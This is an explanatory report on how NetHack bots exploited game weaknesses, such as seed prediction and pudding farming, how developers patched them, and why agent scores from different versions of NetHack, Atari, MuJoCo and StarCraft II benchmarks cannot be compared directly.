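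The bot was a modified copy of NetHack, so it could read everything the game normally hides from players. It searched ahead with fork, an operating system command that makes an exact duplicate of a running program. The team divided the game into phases, such as "get one wish", and the bot solved them in order.

1. The local game ran until it was waiting for a key, and then duplicated itself.
2. The duplicate attempted the phase with a fixed series of commands.
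3. If the attempt failed, the duplicate shut down. The original drew one random number, for instance by bumping into the wall, and made another duplicate.
4. If the attempt succeeded, the duplicate passed its list of actions to the original, which repeated them and moved on to the next phase.

If a drink from the fountain produces a wish at one in every 1,000 positions of the generator, the bot makes about 1,000 duplicates on average before one succeeds. It then sends the server the matching number of bumps into a wall, followed by a single drink. Anyone watching on NAO sees the character walk into a wall many times and then get a wish on its first drink.

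This made the strategy very simple. The program was about 3,000 lines, mostly if-statements. In the Sanctum, the level where the high priest of Moloch guards the Amulet, the bot jumped blindly to the altar and tried to kill the priest in one blow. That almost always failed, but the failures happened in duplicates of the game, and the bot sent only the successful sequence to the server.

SWAGGINZZZ won in 2,087 turns, 43 fewer than the unassisted human record of 2,130. It used about 90 wishes. The game lasted 7 minutes and 15 seconds, and the bot played only about the last minute. According to NetHackWiki, the fastest win without a known seed took a player called Luxidream 52 minutes, in release 3.6.6.

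SWAGGINZZZ sent the server only keystrokes, but it had access to the game's hidden data because it reconstructed them on its own machine. Its win is therefore poor evidence of skill at NetHack. It faced almost no uncertainty and could correct any mistake on its own machine before playing the move on the server, whereas BotHack had to deduce what its wands did and survive monsters it had not foreseen.

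Prediction has also led to very fast wins in NetHack variants. A player called nht used a set seed and a known bug to win a game of UnNetHack in 363 turns and 16 seconds. NetHackWiki lists Luxidream's record separately from such seeded games.

### Why the copies drifted apart

The method required the local game and the server's game to draw the same random numbers in the same order. Achieving this was much harder than finding the seed, and pellsson describes several failures.

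The first came from the team's own code. To decide how to answer a prompt that appears when a character puts on a ring, the bot called an existing NetHack function. That function drew a random number, so the local copy moved one random number ahead of the server. The team then banned the bot's decision code from calling the game's own functions.

Antholes, which are rooms full of ants, could also make a recorded win replay perfectly on one attempt and fail on the next. The kind of ant depended on the game's start time, not on the random number generator, so the replay matched only when started in one second out of every three. A player who knew the seed but not the start time still could not have reproduced the game reliably.

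Another failure occurred in the Valley of the Dead, the first level of Gehennom. NetHack names some of the corpses there after earlier players. The server had a list of earlier players, but the bot always ran in a clean installation without one, so it drew one fewer random number.

The team also misread one of the game's rules. The Wizard of Yendor has to leave his tower during a winning game, so the character turned into a master mind flayer and attacked him with psychic blasts to provoke him. Sometimes he stayed where he was. He seldom starts asleep, though the team had assumed he always did, and the blasts do not wake him when he is asleep.

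Such errors ended a series of earlier games on NAO. Whenever the copies fell out of sync, the team saved the game and quit, to avoid suspicion in the players' chat channel, and started again under a new name. They chose the name SWAGGINZZZ after using up many they liked better. They did not report how many attempts failed, so the method's success rate is unknown.

### Why the 2009 fixes did not stop it

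By March 2009, NAO had two defences, an unpredictable seed and reseeding every hundred numbers or so. The unpredictable seed did not stop SWAGGINZZZ, because the bot's table contained every seed. Reseeding would have stopped it, because its local copy would have stopped matching the server's game almost immediately. The copy matched from the opening to the final offering, so periodic reseeding cannot have been active in that game.

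NAO's game probably used an unpredictable seed by the time the team built its 100 GB table. If the seed had still come from the clock, the team could have tried the few hundred seconds around the start time, as Sartak did in 2009, and would have had no reason to build the table. This evidence is indirect, but it fits pellsson's remark that the game received a new seed each time it started or loaded.

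The most likely explanation is that NAO lost the reseeding when it moved to a new release. Paxed had changed NAO's copy of 3.4.3, not the DevTeam's official code, and NetHackWiki describes both fixes under that release. Anyone installing a later release would have had to add them again. The official code did not include a replacement. Debian's *fixes36.1*, a copy of the DevTeam's complete list of changes in 3.6.1, has no entry on choosing seeds or replacing them during play. Neither pellsson nor NetHackWiki records when or why NAO's reseeding stopped, so a deliberate removal is also possible.

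### What changed in 3.6.2

NetHack 3.6.2 came out on 7 May 2019, according to NetHackWiki's *NetHack 3.6.2*. Its change log, available as Debian's *fixes36.2*, lists two relevant changes. The game began using ISAAC64 for its random numbers, a 64-bit version of the generator that the first reader had suggested in 2009. The core game and the display also began using separate generators.

The NetHack DevTeam did not mention either change in its release announcement, which described 3.6.2 as mostly bug fixes. The timing suggests that SWAGGINZZZ prompted the changes, but the log does not include reasons for them.

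ISAAC64 makes it much harder to work out the generator's state from observed rolls. The notes to gno.land's *isaac64*, a software package that implements it, describe it as cryptographically secure and report no practical attack in three decades, though this is a programmer's summary rather than an independent assessment. The core game and the random effects that exist only on the screen now use separate generators, so a player can no longer learn the core game's numbers by watching those effects.

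These changes would have defeated SWAGGINZZZ as built, because every entry in its table was wrong for the new generator. But if a game has only 2^32 seeds, an attacker can still build a new table by creating all 2^32 starting positions and sorting them, however strong the generator is. NetHackWiki's page on the subject attributes the problem to the old generator's short sequence and recommends a type with a much longer one, but a longer sequence would not have prevented this either. The difficulty of building a table depends on the number of possible seeds, as the following estimates show. They assume that the attacker can create a million starting positions per second and needs as much storage per seed as the SWAGGINZZZ team did.

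| Length of seed | Possible games | Time to create them all | Size of the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 4.3 billion | 72 minutes | 100 GB |
| 48 bits | 281 trillion | 9 years | 6.6 million GB |
| 64 bits | 18 billion billion | 585,000 years | 430 billion GB |

The 3.6.2 log does not mention the length of the seed, reseeding during play, or any change to actions such as walking into a wall, which drew a random number without using up a turn. A NetHackWiki user asked whether the DevTeam ever changed such actions, but the page has no answer. The release notes therefore support the conclusion that the 2019 bot would fail on later versions, but not that prediction has become impossible. Settling that would require reading each release's seeding code and checking how each server had configured it.

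According to the NetHack DevTeam (2026), NetHack 5.0 is a direct descendant of 3.6, so it probably inherited the stronger generator. Thacker's 2026 record score on 5.0 did not involve prediction. Thacker crashed the game at a chosen moment to duplicate wands of wishing, which gave extra wishes, until NAO's developers fixed the bug.

The NetHack Learning Environment uses release 3.6.6, four releases after NetHack changed its random number generator. As a further safeguard, *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli et al., 2020) forbids any manipulation of random numbers while an agent is being tested.

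## How do developers patch exploits, and what does a patch change?

Players were discussing pudding farms by 1993, but the DevTeam did not end the practice until release 3.6.0 in December 2015. During those 22 years, players argued about whether the DevTeam needed to end it, and programmers outside the team wrote their own fixes.

### The argument over tedium

According to NetHackWiki's *Farming*, some common farming methods remove most of the challenge of assembling an "ascension kit", the equipment a character needs to win.

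*How to Raise the Perfect Pudding* (The Shrewd Dude, 2006) gave farming instructions in the form of a pet-care leaflet, and other players replied on the newsgroup. Jove joked that farming was its own punishment and predicted that nobody would farm for a win more than once unless they enjoyed it. Cyde Weys compared farming to drugs, as something to try once to see what everyone else was talking about. Jove mocked the dispute in a signature that read, "I take what I'm given. You exploit the game. He's an abusive cheater."

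The replies only partly support Jove's prediction. The Shrewd Dude had farmed once. Byron Jeff farmed repeatedly, and when he got tired of it he put a dead pudding in an icebox so that he could revive it when he needed more items. Kamen K. called the others insane but admitted to an urge to start a farm, and less than four hours later asked how to get a pudding named First down two levels to an altar.

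In February 2005, twenty months before Jove's remark, *Nethack farming bot* (Boender, 2005) described a program by Benjamin Schieder that could already do the farming. It fed the character, sacrificed the corpses and prayed. It stopped when something critical happened, such as the character turning to stone or coming close to death, presumably so that a person could take over. Boender wondered whether the DevTeam would now do something about farming, which it did almost eleven years later.

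Automated pudding farming was still risky. NetHackWiki's *Talk:Pudding farming* quotes Berry, who won with the largest possible score. Berry said that some experts used bots and others pasted in 1,000 turns of commands, and that their mistakes led to "really stupid deaths".

### What release 3.6.0 changed

The DevTeam's change log for the release, available as Debian's *fixes36.0*, includes the general entry 'weaken "farming" strategies' and several specific ones. Cloned creatures of any species no longer leave random items when they die. The game tracks which monsters were cloned, and cloned and revived monsters are worth fewer points than ordinary ones.

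Developers also removed pudding corpses, a change that another entry describes only as the corpses behaving "somewhat differently than before". According to NetHackWiki's *Glob*, black puddings, brown puddings, gray oozes and green slimes now leave a lump called a glob when killed. Players cannot sacrifice globs, and the monsters leave nothing else except what they were already carrying. Globs on the same or neighbouring squares merge into one.

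A farm of 600 black puddings used to produce 600 corpses and about 100 random items. Under the new rules, it produces one glob. Each pudding adds 20 units of nutrition, so the glob contains 12,000 units, as much as 48 of the old corpses. It weighs more than thirteen live puddings.

The rule about clones is useful even though puddings leave only globs, because it also covers gremlins, which divide too. The reduction for revived monsters applies to players who repeatedly revive and kill the same monster.

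Sources disagree about which version made the change. Küttler and colleagues placed the patch in versions "above 3.6.0", which could mean that 3.6.0 still allowed farming. NetHackWiki gives 3.6.0, and the changes do appear in that version's log. The log file has a revision date of April 2018, so someone could have added the entries later. The log for 3.6.1 removes this doubt for globs, because one entry describes a black pudding's remains as "glob in 3.6.0, corpse in 3.4.x and 3.3.x".

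The change also harmed players who had never farmed. Because of a bug, black pudding globs in 3.6.0 could not give the resistances to poison, cold and shock that the corpses had given. The DevTeam fixed this in 3.6.1, more than two years later. At least nine entries in the 3.6.1 log deal with globs, including how they merge, how they age and which messages appear when a character eats one. According to NetHackWiki, players can now divide a pudding a few times to get several globs for the resistances.

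Release 3.6.0 also made "Elbereth" less effective as protection. That affected ordinary players as well as farmers.

### Other remedies for the same weakness

Pudding farming relied on an endless supply of puddings and a reward for each kill. The DevTeam patched it by removing most of the reward, but did not change the supply.

SLASH'EM, an older variant, removes only part of the reward for farming puddings. Monsters without hands never leave random items, but puddings still leave corpses, which a farmer can eat for resistances or sacrifice. The character's god often sends minions, who kill the whole herd unless the farmer deals with the minions.

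In 2011, users of NetHackWiki's discussion page looked for ways around SLASH'EM's rule. One suggested using magic to turn the puddings into other monsters before killing them, but a transformed pudding turns back into a pudding instead of dying. Turning the new monster to stone and back should make the change permanent, but the users thought this was too much work. They found it easier to farm in other ways, such as using a throne to summon endless monsters or visiting the gypsies, which one user described as a source of about 120 more or less free wishes. Players could therefore still get an endless supply of items.

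UnNetHack also limits the supply of puddings. When a pudding divides, the game halves its maximum hit points along with its current ones. A pudding with a maximum of 40 becomes two with maximums of about 20, then four with about 10. The maximums never add up to more than 40, so that first pudding can never lead to more than 40 kills, however long the farmer waits for the herd to heal. A farm of 600 kills would need at least fifteen such puddings, and each sink supplies only one. UnNetHack's puddings also leave no random items.

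A player-made patch in the NetHack Patch Database takes a similar approach. Its first setting, NO_FARMING, limits even a careful farmer to slightly fewer puddings than the original pudding's maximum hit points, and each new pudding has two hit points. It also removes any item that the pudding would have corroded or rotted, and it prevents players from reviving puddings, which would have ended Byron Jeff's use of the icebox. The second setting, NO_CAMPING, makes the gods lose interest in repeated sacrifices of the same kind of corpse and gradually lengthens the required wait between prayers. Hundreds of such patches exist, but according to NetHackWiki's *Patch*, players now release fewer of them, especially since the DevTeam opened its development code to the public.

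NetHack 4 does not restrict farming. It adds pudding splitting to the game's official conducts, which are voluntary challenges that a player keeps or breaks.

| Game or patch | Player who never farms | Bot that farms |
|---|---|---|
| NetHack 3.6.0 | Can no longer sacrifice the remains of four kinds of monster | Gets food and few points |
| SLASH'EM | Gets no random items from any monster without hands | Gets resistances and gifts from its god, but must fight minions |
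| UnNetHack | Gets no random items from puddings | Runs out of puddings and gets no random items |
| Player-made patch | Must vary sacrifices and wait longer between prayers | Runs out of puddings and gets fewer items |
| NetHack 4 | Notices no difference | Gets the full reward, but the game records that it split puddings |

SLASH'EM's rule hurts ordinary players the most, because it applies to every monster without hands. NetHack 4's approach does not hurt them, and it is the most useful for judging a bot, since anyone who checks the conducts can separate wins that involved splitting from wins that did not. The measure is crude, however, because a character who accidentally splits one pudding with an iron sword breaks the conduct, and so does one who kills thousands.

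### How developers learn of weaknesses

In its announcement of the latest release (NetHack DevTeam, 2026), the DevTeam asks players to check a list of known bugs before submitting a report form, and also welcomes code corrections on GitHub. NetHack DevTeam's *Bugs Lists* gives each bug a number and a status. For example, bug C367-27, which left monsters stuck in vault walls, is marked "Fixed". A fix can be wrong. The 3.6.0 log includes a second repair of a rolling-boulder bug because the first reversed the test it was meant to correct.

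Other weaknesses become known because players show them off. TASVideos, a site for tool-assisted speedruns, has a long page of tricks that work in release 3.4.3. According to a note at the top, many of them stopped working in later versions, in some cases because the developers had seen speedrunners use them. The note doesn't list those cases, but several tricks on the page closely match entries in the 3.6.0 log.

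- **Unlimited hit points.** Losing an experience level took away a roughly constant number of maximum hit points, while a failed attempt to change shape could raise the character's level and multiply them. A character with 20 hit points who doubled them and then lost 10, over and over, would have more than ten million after twenty rounds. The attempt could also kill the character, so speedrunners controlled the random numbers, and other players used large stocks of amulets of life saving from farms. The 3.6.0 log has entries against both halves of the cycle.
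- **Gold from statues.** The game counted a monster's gold as a number but treated gold in a statue as an item. A monster that a player turned to stone and back could end up with both. The log records the repair, and 3.6.0 also made standard a formerly optional system in which gold in the pack is an ordinary item.
- **Teleporting with the Amulet.** Characters carrying the Amulet cannot normally teleport between levels. If a monster triggered the teleport, the game checked for the Amulet at once but moved the character only after the other monsters had acted. A character who picked up the Amulet in between could take it along.
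- **Holding an item that no longer existed.** If a candle burned out, a cursed figurine came to life or a player used a cream pie while the character was holding it, the game could go on treating the item as held after releasing its memory. The log has a repair for each of these three cases.

The log does not include reasons, so the DevTeam may have learned of any of these from an ordinary bug report. The entry about the Amulet describes the teleport as "feasible--but not practical". TASVideos calls it the fastest known way to carry the Amulet back up, although even the simplest ways to set it up are complicated.

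Speedrunners and expert players also find uses for bugs that seem harmless. Players had considered gold duplication irrelevant until Berry pointed out that enough gold would overflow the game's counter and turn negative. Negative gold has negative weight, so the character could carry as much as the player liked.

Some players report bugs by using them to win in public. One of them, Demo, has won NetHack and its variants about 300 times. According to Thacker, Demo entered a "hacked run" in the Junethack tournament almost every year to demonstrate the bugs found since the last one.

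### The 2026 item duplication

In August 2026 Joseph Thacker, who looks for security flaws, tried to do the same by having OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Daybreak Blue model examine the code of NetHack 5.0. Within a few hours the model found a memory error in the code that handles the player's terminal. The error let a player crash the game at any moment, whereas other crashes happen only during particular actions. Demo had suspected a problem in the same area a year earlier.

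Players can exploit a crash because NetHack stores the state of a level and the character in separate records. If the game stops after updating only one, the two records can list the same item in different places. When the game recovers, it combines them, and the item exists twice. Release 3.6.0 had already fixed an older bug in which a dropped connection could duplicate gold from a shop's floor.

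Thacker reproduced the method on NAO and duplicated wands of wishing and unique artifacts. NAO announces every wish in a chat channel, so other players soon noticed the stream of wishes and alerted the developers. One of them, dtype, fixed the bug, then made a second fix because there was a way around the first. NAO credited Thacker on its main page for reporting the bug.

The fix came before Thacker could duplicate dilithium crystals, the easiest way to set a record, but it did not remove what the character already had. Thacker used the remaining wishes and scrolls for the kraken farm that set the record. NAO kept the score on its 5.0 leaderboard, which covers games from before and after the fix. Other players can still farm krakens, but they can no longer use this bug to duplicate wishes to prepare.

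Thacker's case also shows that finding a weakness can now take much less expertise than it used to. Thacker admitted being much less skilled than Demo at finding such flaws by reading code. The model found the flaw that way instead, although Thacker still had to turn the crash into a score.

### What NetHack 5.0 changed

The DevTeam warned that 5.0.0, as a ".0 version", might contain bugs. The release also deliberately changes many rules, and several of the changes reduce the rewards of repetition. According to NetHackWiki's *NetHack 5.0.0*, the luck a character gains from a sacrifice now depends on the value of the monster, so a player cannot reach maximum luck by sacrificing many weak ones. Each artifact that a god can give requires a sacrifice of a minimum value. Most monsters no longer leave food as a random item. The wand of wishing starts with one charge, and recharging it gives no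 more than one.

Other changes make the game easier. More healing potions and other useful items appear early, poison can no longer kill a character outright, and picking up the Amulet grants a wish.

The dungeon is also less predictable. Ordinary levels can contain "themed rooms" with unusual shapes or contents, and Gehennom has more varied terrain, including lava and caverns. Most special levels, which have a fixed design, can now be flipped horizontally, vertically or both. Saved games from earlier releases do not work in 5.0.0, so players cannot bring in characters that became rich under the old rules.

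### What a patch does to an existing bot

A patch can make a bot fail even though the bot's code has not changed. If someone ran BotHack on NetHack 3.6.0, its character could still find a black pudding and split it by hitting it with iron, but killing the puddings would not produce the amulets, armour and other items that the bot needed for the rest of the game. The character would probably reach Gehennom about as well equipped as the one Demogorgon killed in December 2014. It would also be at greater risk because 3.6.0 weakened "Elbereth". This is a prediction, since Krajíček's milestones end almost six months before 3.6.0 came out.

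In May 2026, a commenter on LWN's report of the 5.0.0 release recommended getting some rusty iron and farming puddings, perhaps as a joke. A person who followed this old advice would see the globs and soon give up. A symbolic bot would keep farming unless its programmer had written a rule for stopping when a farm produces nothing.

Even a small change can endanger a bot's character. When a character was close to choking on a meal, 3.4.3 displayed the question "Stop eating?", and the safe answer was yes. Release 3.6.0 replaced it with "Continue eating?", to which the safe answer is no. The change made the game safer for people, who read the question, but a bot that always answered yes at that point would have saved its character in the old release and might choke it to death in the new one.

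Release 3.6.0 also made monsters' speed vary somewhat, which would have made Planar, TAEB's decision-maker, less reliable at estimating when monsters would arrive. In 5.0, BotHack would mark the traps and secret doors of the demons' lairs in the wrong places whenever a lair appeared as a mirror image. BotHack's method of getting Excalibur, dipping a long sword into fountains, would also work much less often, except for Knights, and Valkyries no longer start with a long sword.

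Once someone notices the problem, a programmer can correct a bot's answer to a question in a few minutes. Teaching the bot to recognise a mirrored map takes more effort. Replacing the pudding farm would be much harder, because the bot would need another way to become strong enough for Gehennom.

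## Why can scores from different versions not be compared directly?

A patch can make an unchanged bot fail, so scores from different releases are hard to interpret. One bot may have scored higher than another because it plays better or because its release was easier, and readers can't tell which from the two published scores.

### Splitting a gap into two effects

Let J(agent, version) stand for an agent's average result on one version of a game. The result can be a score or the share of games won. Suppose one team publishes J(A, old), and years later another team publishes J(B, new). Subtracting J(A, new) and adding it back leaves the gap unchanged but splits it into two parts:

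J(A, old) − J(B, new) = (J(A, old) − J(A, new)) + (J(A, new) − J(B, new))

The first bracketed term is the version effect, which is how much agent A loses by moving to the new version. The rest is the agent effect, which is how far A is ahead of B when both play the new version.

In an invented example, agent A averages 40 on the old version and 10 on the new one, while agent B averages 15 on the new one. B is better on the new version, but the published scores of 40 for A and 15 for B put A ahead by 25. That gap is the sum of a version effect of 40 − 10 = 30 and an agent effect of 10 − 15 = −5.

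The published scores of 40 and 15 are not enough to separate the version effect from the agent effect. If A had averaged 35 on the new version, the 25-point gap would consist of a version effect of 5 and an agent effect of 20, and A would be the better agent. Any value of J(A, new) is consistent with the published scores, so the only way to find out is to run A on the new version.

Researchers could also run B on the old version, but that would compare how well the bots play the old version, not the new one. If B averages 20 there, A leads by 20 on the old version and B leads by 5 on the new one, and both results are correct. This can happen when A relies on something that only the old version contains, such as a monster it can farm endlessly.

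Researchers who rerun an agent on a new version must also decide what counts as the same agent. For a hand-written bot, that is the code, though its programmer may have to repair it before it will run on the new version. For a neural agent, researchers can test the old network unchanged, which shows whether the learned behaviour still works, or repeat the training on the new version, which shows whether the learning method still works.

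Chance also affects scores. If an agent's score typically varies by 100 points from game to game, its average over 25 games is uncertain by about 20 points, so a five-point difference between agents would be too small to detect.

### What the formula means for NetHack's bots

BotHack won on an older release with the help of pudding farming. Hambro and colleagues wrote in their report on the 2021 contest that, to their knowledge, no bot had ever won on release 3.6.6. Comparing these results directly would suggest that NetHack bots got worse between 2015 and 2021, but the results come from different releases.

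That conclusion would require J(BotHack, 3.6.6), which neither fact gives. *LuckyMera* (Quarantiello, Marzeddu et al., 2023), which presents a framework for building NetHack agents, attributes BotHack's success mostly to an exploit that no longer works. If this is right, the version effect is large and BotHack would do much worse on 3.6.6. But the claim is a judgement about BotHack's history, not a measurement of its score on 3.6.6.

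Scores from different versions can't show whether bots have improved. AutoAscend, the best bot of 2021, may play better than BotHack on 3.6.6 but worse on 3.4.3, where BotHack can farm. The playing conditions also differed. The contest rotated the starting character's role, race, alignment and gender, so every bot had to play weak characters as well as strong ones. One of BotHack's three recorded wins was with a Samurai, which Hambro and colleagues list among the easy roles.

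In the contest's final phase, the organisers ran each submission for 4,096 games, and none won a game. A bot that wins one game in 1,000 would have less than a 2% chance of winning none of them, so the finalists' win rates on 3.6.6 were almost certainly below one in 1,000.

NetHack 3.6.6 is also probably harder for bots than the releases on which BotHack and SWAGGINZZZ won, because each bot depended on a weakness that the DevTeam later addressed. A bot may still be able to win on 3.6.6.

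Scores are much easier to compare when everyone uses the same version. Quarantiello and colleagues developed their bot mainly on the 2021 contest's task and compared its results with those of the entrants, among whom it would have placed in the top six. They did not need to rebuild the other bots, because results for that task already existed.

### A measured case: repeated actions in Atari games

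For Atari games, researchers have measured all four values used in the formula and its alternative. The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), released in 2013, lets programs play dozens of Atari 2600 games. The games have almost no randomness. Each starts in the same state, and the same joystick movements always lead to the same result, so an agent can score well by memorising a sequence of moves and ignoring the screen.

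In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), Machado, Bellemare and colleagues tested an algorithm that does this, called the Brute. It records the sequences of moves it has tried, follows the best one so far and occasionally makes a random move to look for a better one. The researchers compared it with DQN, which trains a neural network to estimate how many points each possible action will eventually bring.

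The researchers then made the games less predictable with "sticky actions". At every step there is a 25% chance that the environment ignores the agent's new action and repeats the previous one. A memorised sequence soon goes wrong, while an agent that watches the screen can correct itself. They trained each algorithm for 50 million frames with and without sticky actions and averaged its scores over the last 100 games.

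| Game | Brute, ordinary rule | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, ordinary rule | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Suppose one paper had published the Brute's Asterix score under the ordinary rule, 6,909, and another had published DQN's score with sticky actions, 3,123. The Brute would appear to lead by 3,786 points. With sticky actions, however, the Brute scores only 308, about a tenth of DQN's score. The apparent lead is the 6,601 points the Brute loses when the rule changes, minus the 2,815 points by which DQN leads when both play with sticky actions. The same reversal occurs in Space Invaders, while DQN leads under both rules in the other three games.

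The Brute is an extreme case, because its designers built it to take advantage of predictable games. DQN's score fell by only 11% in Asterix, and its scores in Seaquest and Space Invaders changed by less than they usually vary between training runs. Another learning method that Machado and colleagues tested, Sarsa(λ) with hand-designed features, lost 18% in Asterix.

Experiments with *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for this kind of research, gave similar results. Sticky actions usually lowered the scores of DQN and its stronger successor, Rainbow, although Rainbow's score in Space Invaders seemed to rise. Rainbow stayed ahead of DQN with or without them. A change of version may therefore shift every score and still preserve the order of agents that play in broadly similar ways. The order may change when one agent depends on the feature that changed. BotHack relied on its farm and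 SWAGGINZZZ on its predictions, so both are closer to the Brute than to DQN.

### What suffixes such as v0 and v5 mean

Researchers usually identify the version of an environment by a suffix on its name. According to *gymnasium 1.3.0*, by the Farama Foundation, every name in Gymnasium ends in a suffix such as "-v0". The foundation maintains Gymnasium, a library that gives many environments a common interface, and the maintainers raise the number by one when they make a change that might affect learning results.

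For example, Gymnasium 1.3.0, released on 22 April 2026 and the latest version in the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes*, moved a small taxi-driving task from v3 to v4 because its rainy-weather option had not worked as documented. Readers can now tell from the name Taxi-v3 that a result comes from the faulty version.

A higher number means only that something changed. It does not mean that the task is harder, or that each version builds on the one before. The current settings for Atari games, in the Farama Foundation's *Environments*, show how confusing this can be. These are four of the names that researchers have used for the game Adventure:

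| Name | Chance of repeating the previous action | Frames for which each chosen action lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Adventure-v0 | 25% | 2, 3 or 4, at random |
| Adventure-v4 | 0% | 2, 3 or 4, at random |
| AdventureNoFrameskip-v4 | 0% | 1 |
| ALE/Adventure-v5 | 25% | 4 |

Version 4 removed sticky actions and version 5 restored them. AdventureNoFrameskip-v4 has neither source of randomness, so an agent can replay memorised moves. Since the 0.11 releases of ALE, the maintainers have registered only the NoFrameskip-v4 and v5 names for each game, but researchers can still recreate the others by choosing the settings. The documentation warns that sticky actions can lower an agent's performance and advises checking the settings when comparing training results.

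Sometimes an environment changes while its version suffix stays the same. In the older Farama Foundation documentation for the v5 version of Amidar, another Atari game, each action lasts five frames and the agent can choose from all 18 joystick actions. ALE 0.7.4, released on 17 February 2022, changed the v5 defaults to four frames per action and only the actions that have an effect in each game, according to the Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes*. At 60 frames per second, an agent now makes 15 decisions a second instead of 12, and it usually has fewer actions to choose from. A score on "ALE/Amidar-v5" is therefore ambiguous unless the researchers also report which ALE release they used.

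Separate copies of the software cause the same problem. OpenAI copied an existing Python version of ALE to make Atari-Py, which it used in Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium v1.0*, Atari-Py did not receive the bug fixes and new games added to the original ALE. Two laboratories could therefore test agents on the same game with different code. The maintainers replaced Atari-Py in ALE 0.7.0, in September 2021.

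The latest release listed in ALE's notes, 0.12.0 (29 May 2026), fixes an error in the optional continuous controls that made agents do something else when they tried to move down and left. The main environment names still end in v5, so readers need the release number to tell apart results obtained with those controls before and after the fix.

Settings outside the environment can also change a result. Researchers often put a wrapper, a layer of extra code, between the game and the agent. A wrapper might combine several frames into one observation, for example. According to the Farama Foundation's *Release Notes*, the Gymnasium developers once proposed giving wrappers version numbers too, because wrapper details affect performance. Gymnasium 1.0.0 instead kept wrapper names without numbers and added a change log for each wrapper.

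### Missing contact forces in MuJoCo

A suffix describes the environment, but the environment may run on other software that changes independently. MuJoCo is a physics simulator in which researchers train simulated robots to walk, run or reach for objects. In Ant, one of its standard tasks, a four-legged robot has to move forward as fast as it can. In versions 2 and 3, the agent received 111 numbers at each step. The first 27 described the robot's position and movement, and the other 84 described the forces on its body parts from contact with the ground or with each other.

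Those 84 numbers became zero after an update to the simulator, although the name Ant-v2 stayed the same. In *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*, an early bug report on GitHub, a user pointed out that the rewards in Ant and in Humanoid, a two-legged task, now depended on which release of MuJoCo was installed. A later user, JamesKCS (2022), ran Ant-v2 for 10 million steps with random actions and never saw a nonzero contact force.

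The direct effect on the score was probably small. The reward includes a penalty for hard contacts, which can be estimated from the current rules of the Farama Foundation's *Ant*. These limit each contact force to between −1 and 1 and set the penalty at 0.0005 times the sum of the squared forces. With 78 forces, the penalty is at most 0.039 points per step, or 39 points over a full game of 1,000 steps. A robot earns 1,000 points in that time just by staying upright. The loss of information may have mattered more, since the agent could no longer detect when its feet touched the ground.

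The maintainers changed what the agent observes in each of the next two versions.

| Version of Ant | Numbers the agent receives by default | Contact forces |
|---|---|---|
| v2 and v3 | 111 | Included, but always zero with some simulator releases |
| v4 | 27 | Left out unless the researcher switches them on |
| v5 | 105 | Included, without six numbers that were always zero |

A network with 27 inputs cannot run on v5 with the default settings, so a team that wants to compare an old v4 agent on v5 has to change the settings or retrain the agent.

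Version 5 also fixed an error in Ant's rewards. The robot had been earning its point for being healthy even on steps when it was not. By default the game ends as soon as the robot becomes unhealthy, so the error added only about one point per game. Yet the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* reports that learning became faster after the fix, so even a tiny error in the score can affect what an agent learns. In another task, one of the robot's feet had a friction of 1.9 and the other 0.9, until version 5 made them equal.

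According to the Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo*, versions 2 and 3 of its tasks give identical training results with default settings. Results from those versions are also comparable with version 4, except for Ant and the Humanoid tasks. Moving from version 4 to version 5 generally changes training results, but HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, behaves identically in both. The effect of a version change therefore has to be checked for each task.

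The maintainers now recommend version 5 and keep version 4 so that researchers can reproduce older results. Version 5 accepts any release of the MuJoCo simulator from 2.3.3 onwards, and MuJoCo had reached at least 3.5.0 by February 2026. Two laboratories can therefore both report results on Ant-v5 while using different MuJoCo releases. For exact reproduction, the maintainers advise using the same simulator release and random seed, since even the order of arithmetic operations can change the outcome slightly.

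Old versions also become harder to run. In June 2025, Gymnasium 1.2.0 moved the version 2 and 3 tasks to a separate package, because nobody maintained the software that connected them to the simulator and it was holding back support for newer Python versions. Each time this happens, a comparison that needs J(B, old) takes more work.

### Two builds of StarCraft II

In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), teams of agents fight small battles in StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game from Blizzard. Each agent controls one soldier or vehicle, the game's own AI controls the enemy, and the usual score is the percentage of battles won. The benchmark dates from 2019 and runs on the full game, which Blizzard has updated over the years.

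*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019), the original SMAC paper, reports that QMIX, a method for training agents as a team, won 97% of battles in one scenario, 69% in another called MMM2 and only 1% in a third called corridor. WhiRL, the research group behind the benchmark, warns in its *SMAC* code repository against comparing new runs with the data from that paper, because StarCraft II has changed. According to WhiRL, in a later copy of the repository, the paper's results come from version 4.6.2.69232, not 4.10, and performance is not always comparable between them.

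*HAVEN* (2021), which introduces a method for training teams of bots, and *Mingling Foresight with Imagination* (2022) both describe version 4.6.2 of StarCraft II as harder than 4.10. Both papers used 4.6.2 because the benchmark's designers had set the difficulty ratings on that version. Some of *HAVEN*'s results for existing methods differed from published ones, and the paper suggests that inconsistent versions might explain this.

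If version 4.10 is easier, the version change makes new agents look better, the opposite of the NetHack case. Suppose a new method wins 85% of MMM2 battles on 4.10. It appears to beat QMIX's published 69% by 16 points, but if QMIX would win 90% on 4.10, the new method is 5 points worse. The 85% and 90% are invented, but this mistake can happen whenever a paper copies old results into a table next to new ones.

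It is less clear how often the change of build reverses a ranking. *Mingling Foresight with Imagination* predicts that the order of algorithms would not change much on 4.10, but reports no test of this. *RiskQ* (2023), which presents another training method, reports its main experiments on 4.6.2 and a repeat of the MMM2 scenario on 4.10 with its own method, two related ones and a fine-tuned QMIX. RiskQ still performed strongly, which supports the idea that a good method stays good, but only for one scenario.

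Researchers have also moved to a harder benchmark. *SMACv2* (2022) reports that the best algorithms had come close to perfect results on the original, and that an agent that knew only how much time had passed could still win a notable share of battles in many scenarios. Like the Brute, this agent follows a fixed plan without looking at the game. The new benchmark generates battles at random and tests agents on ones they have not seen before.

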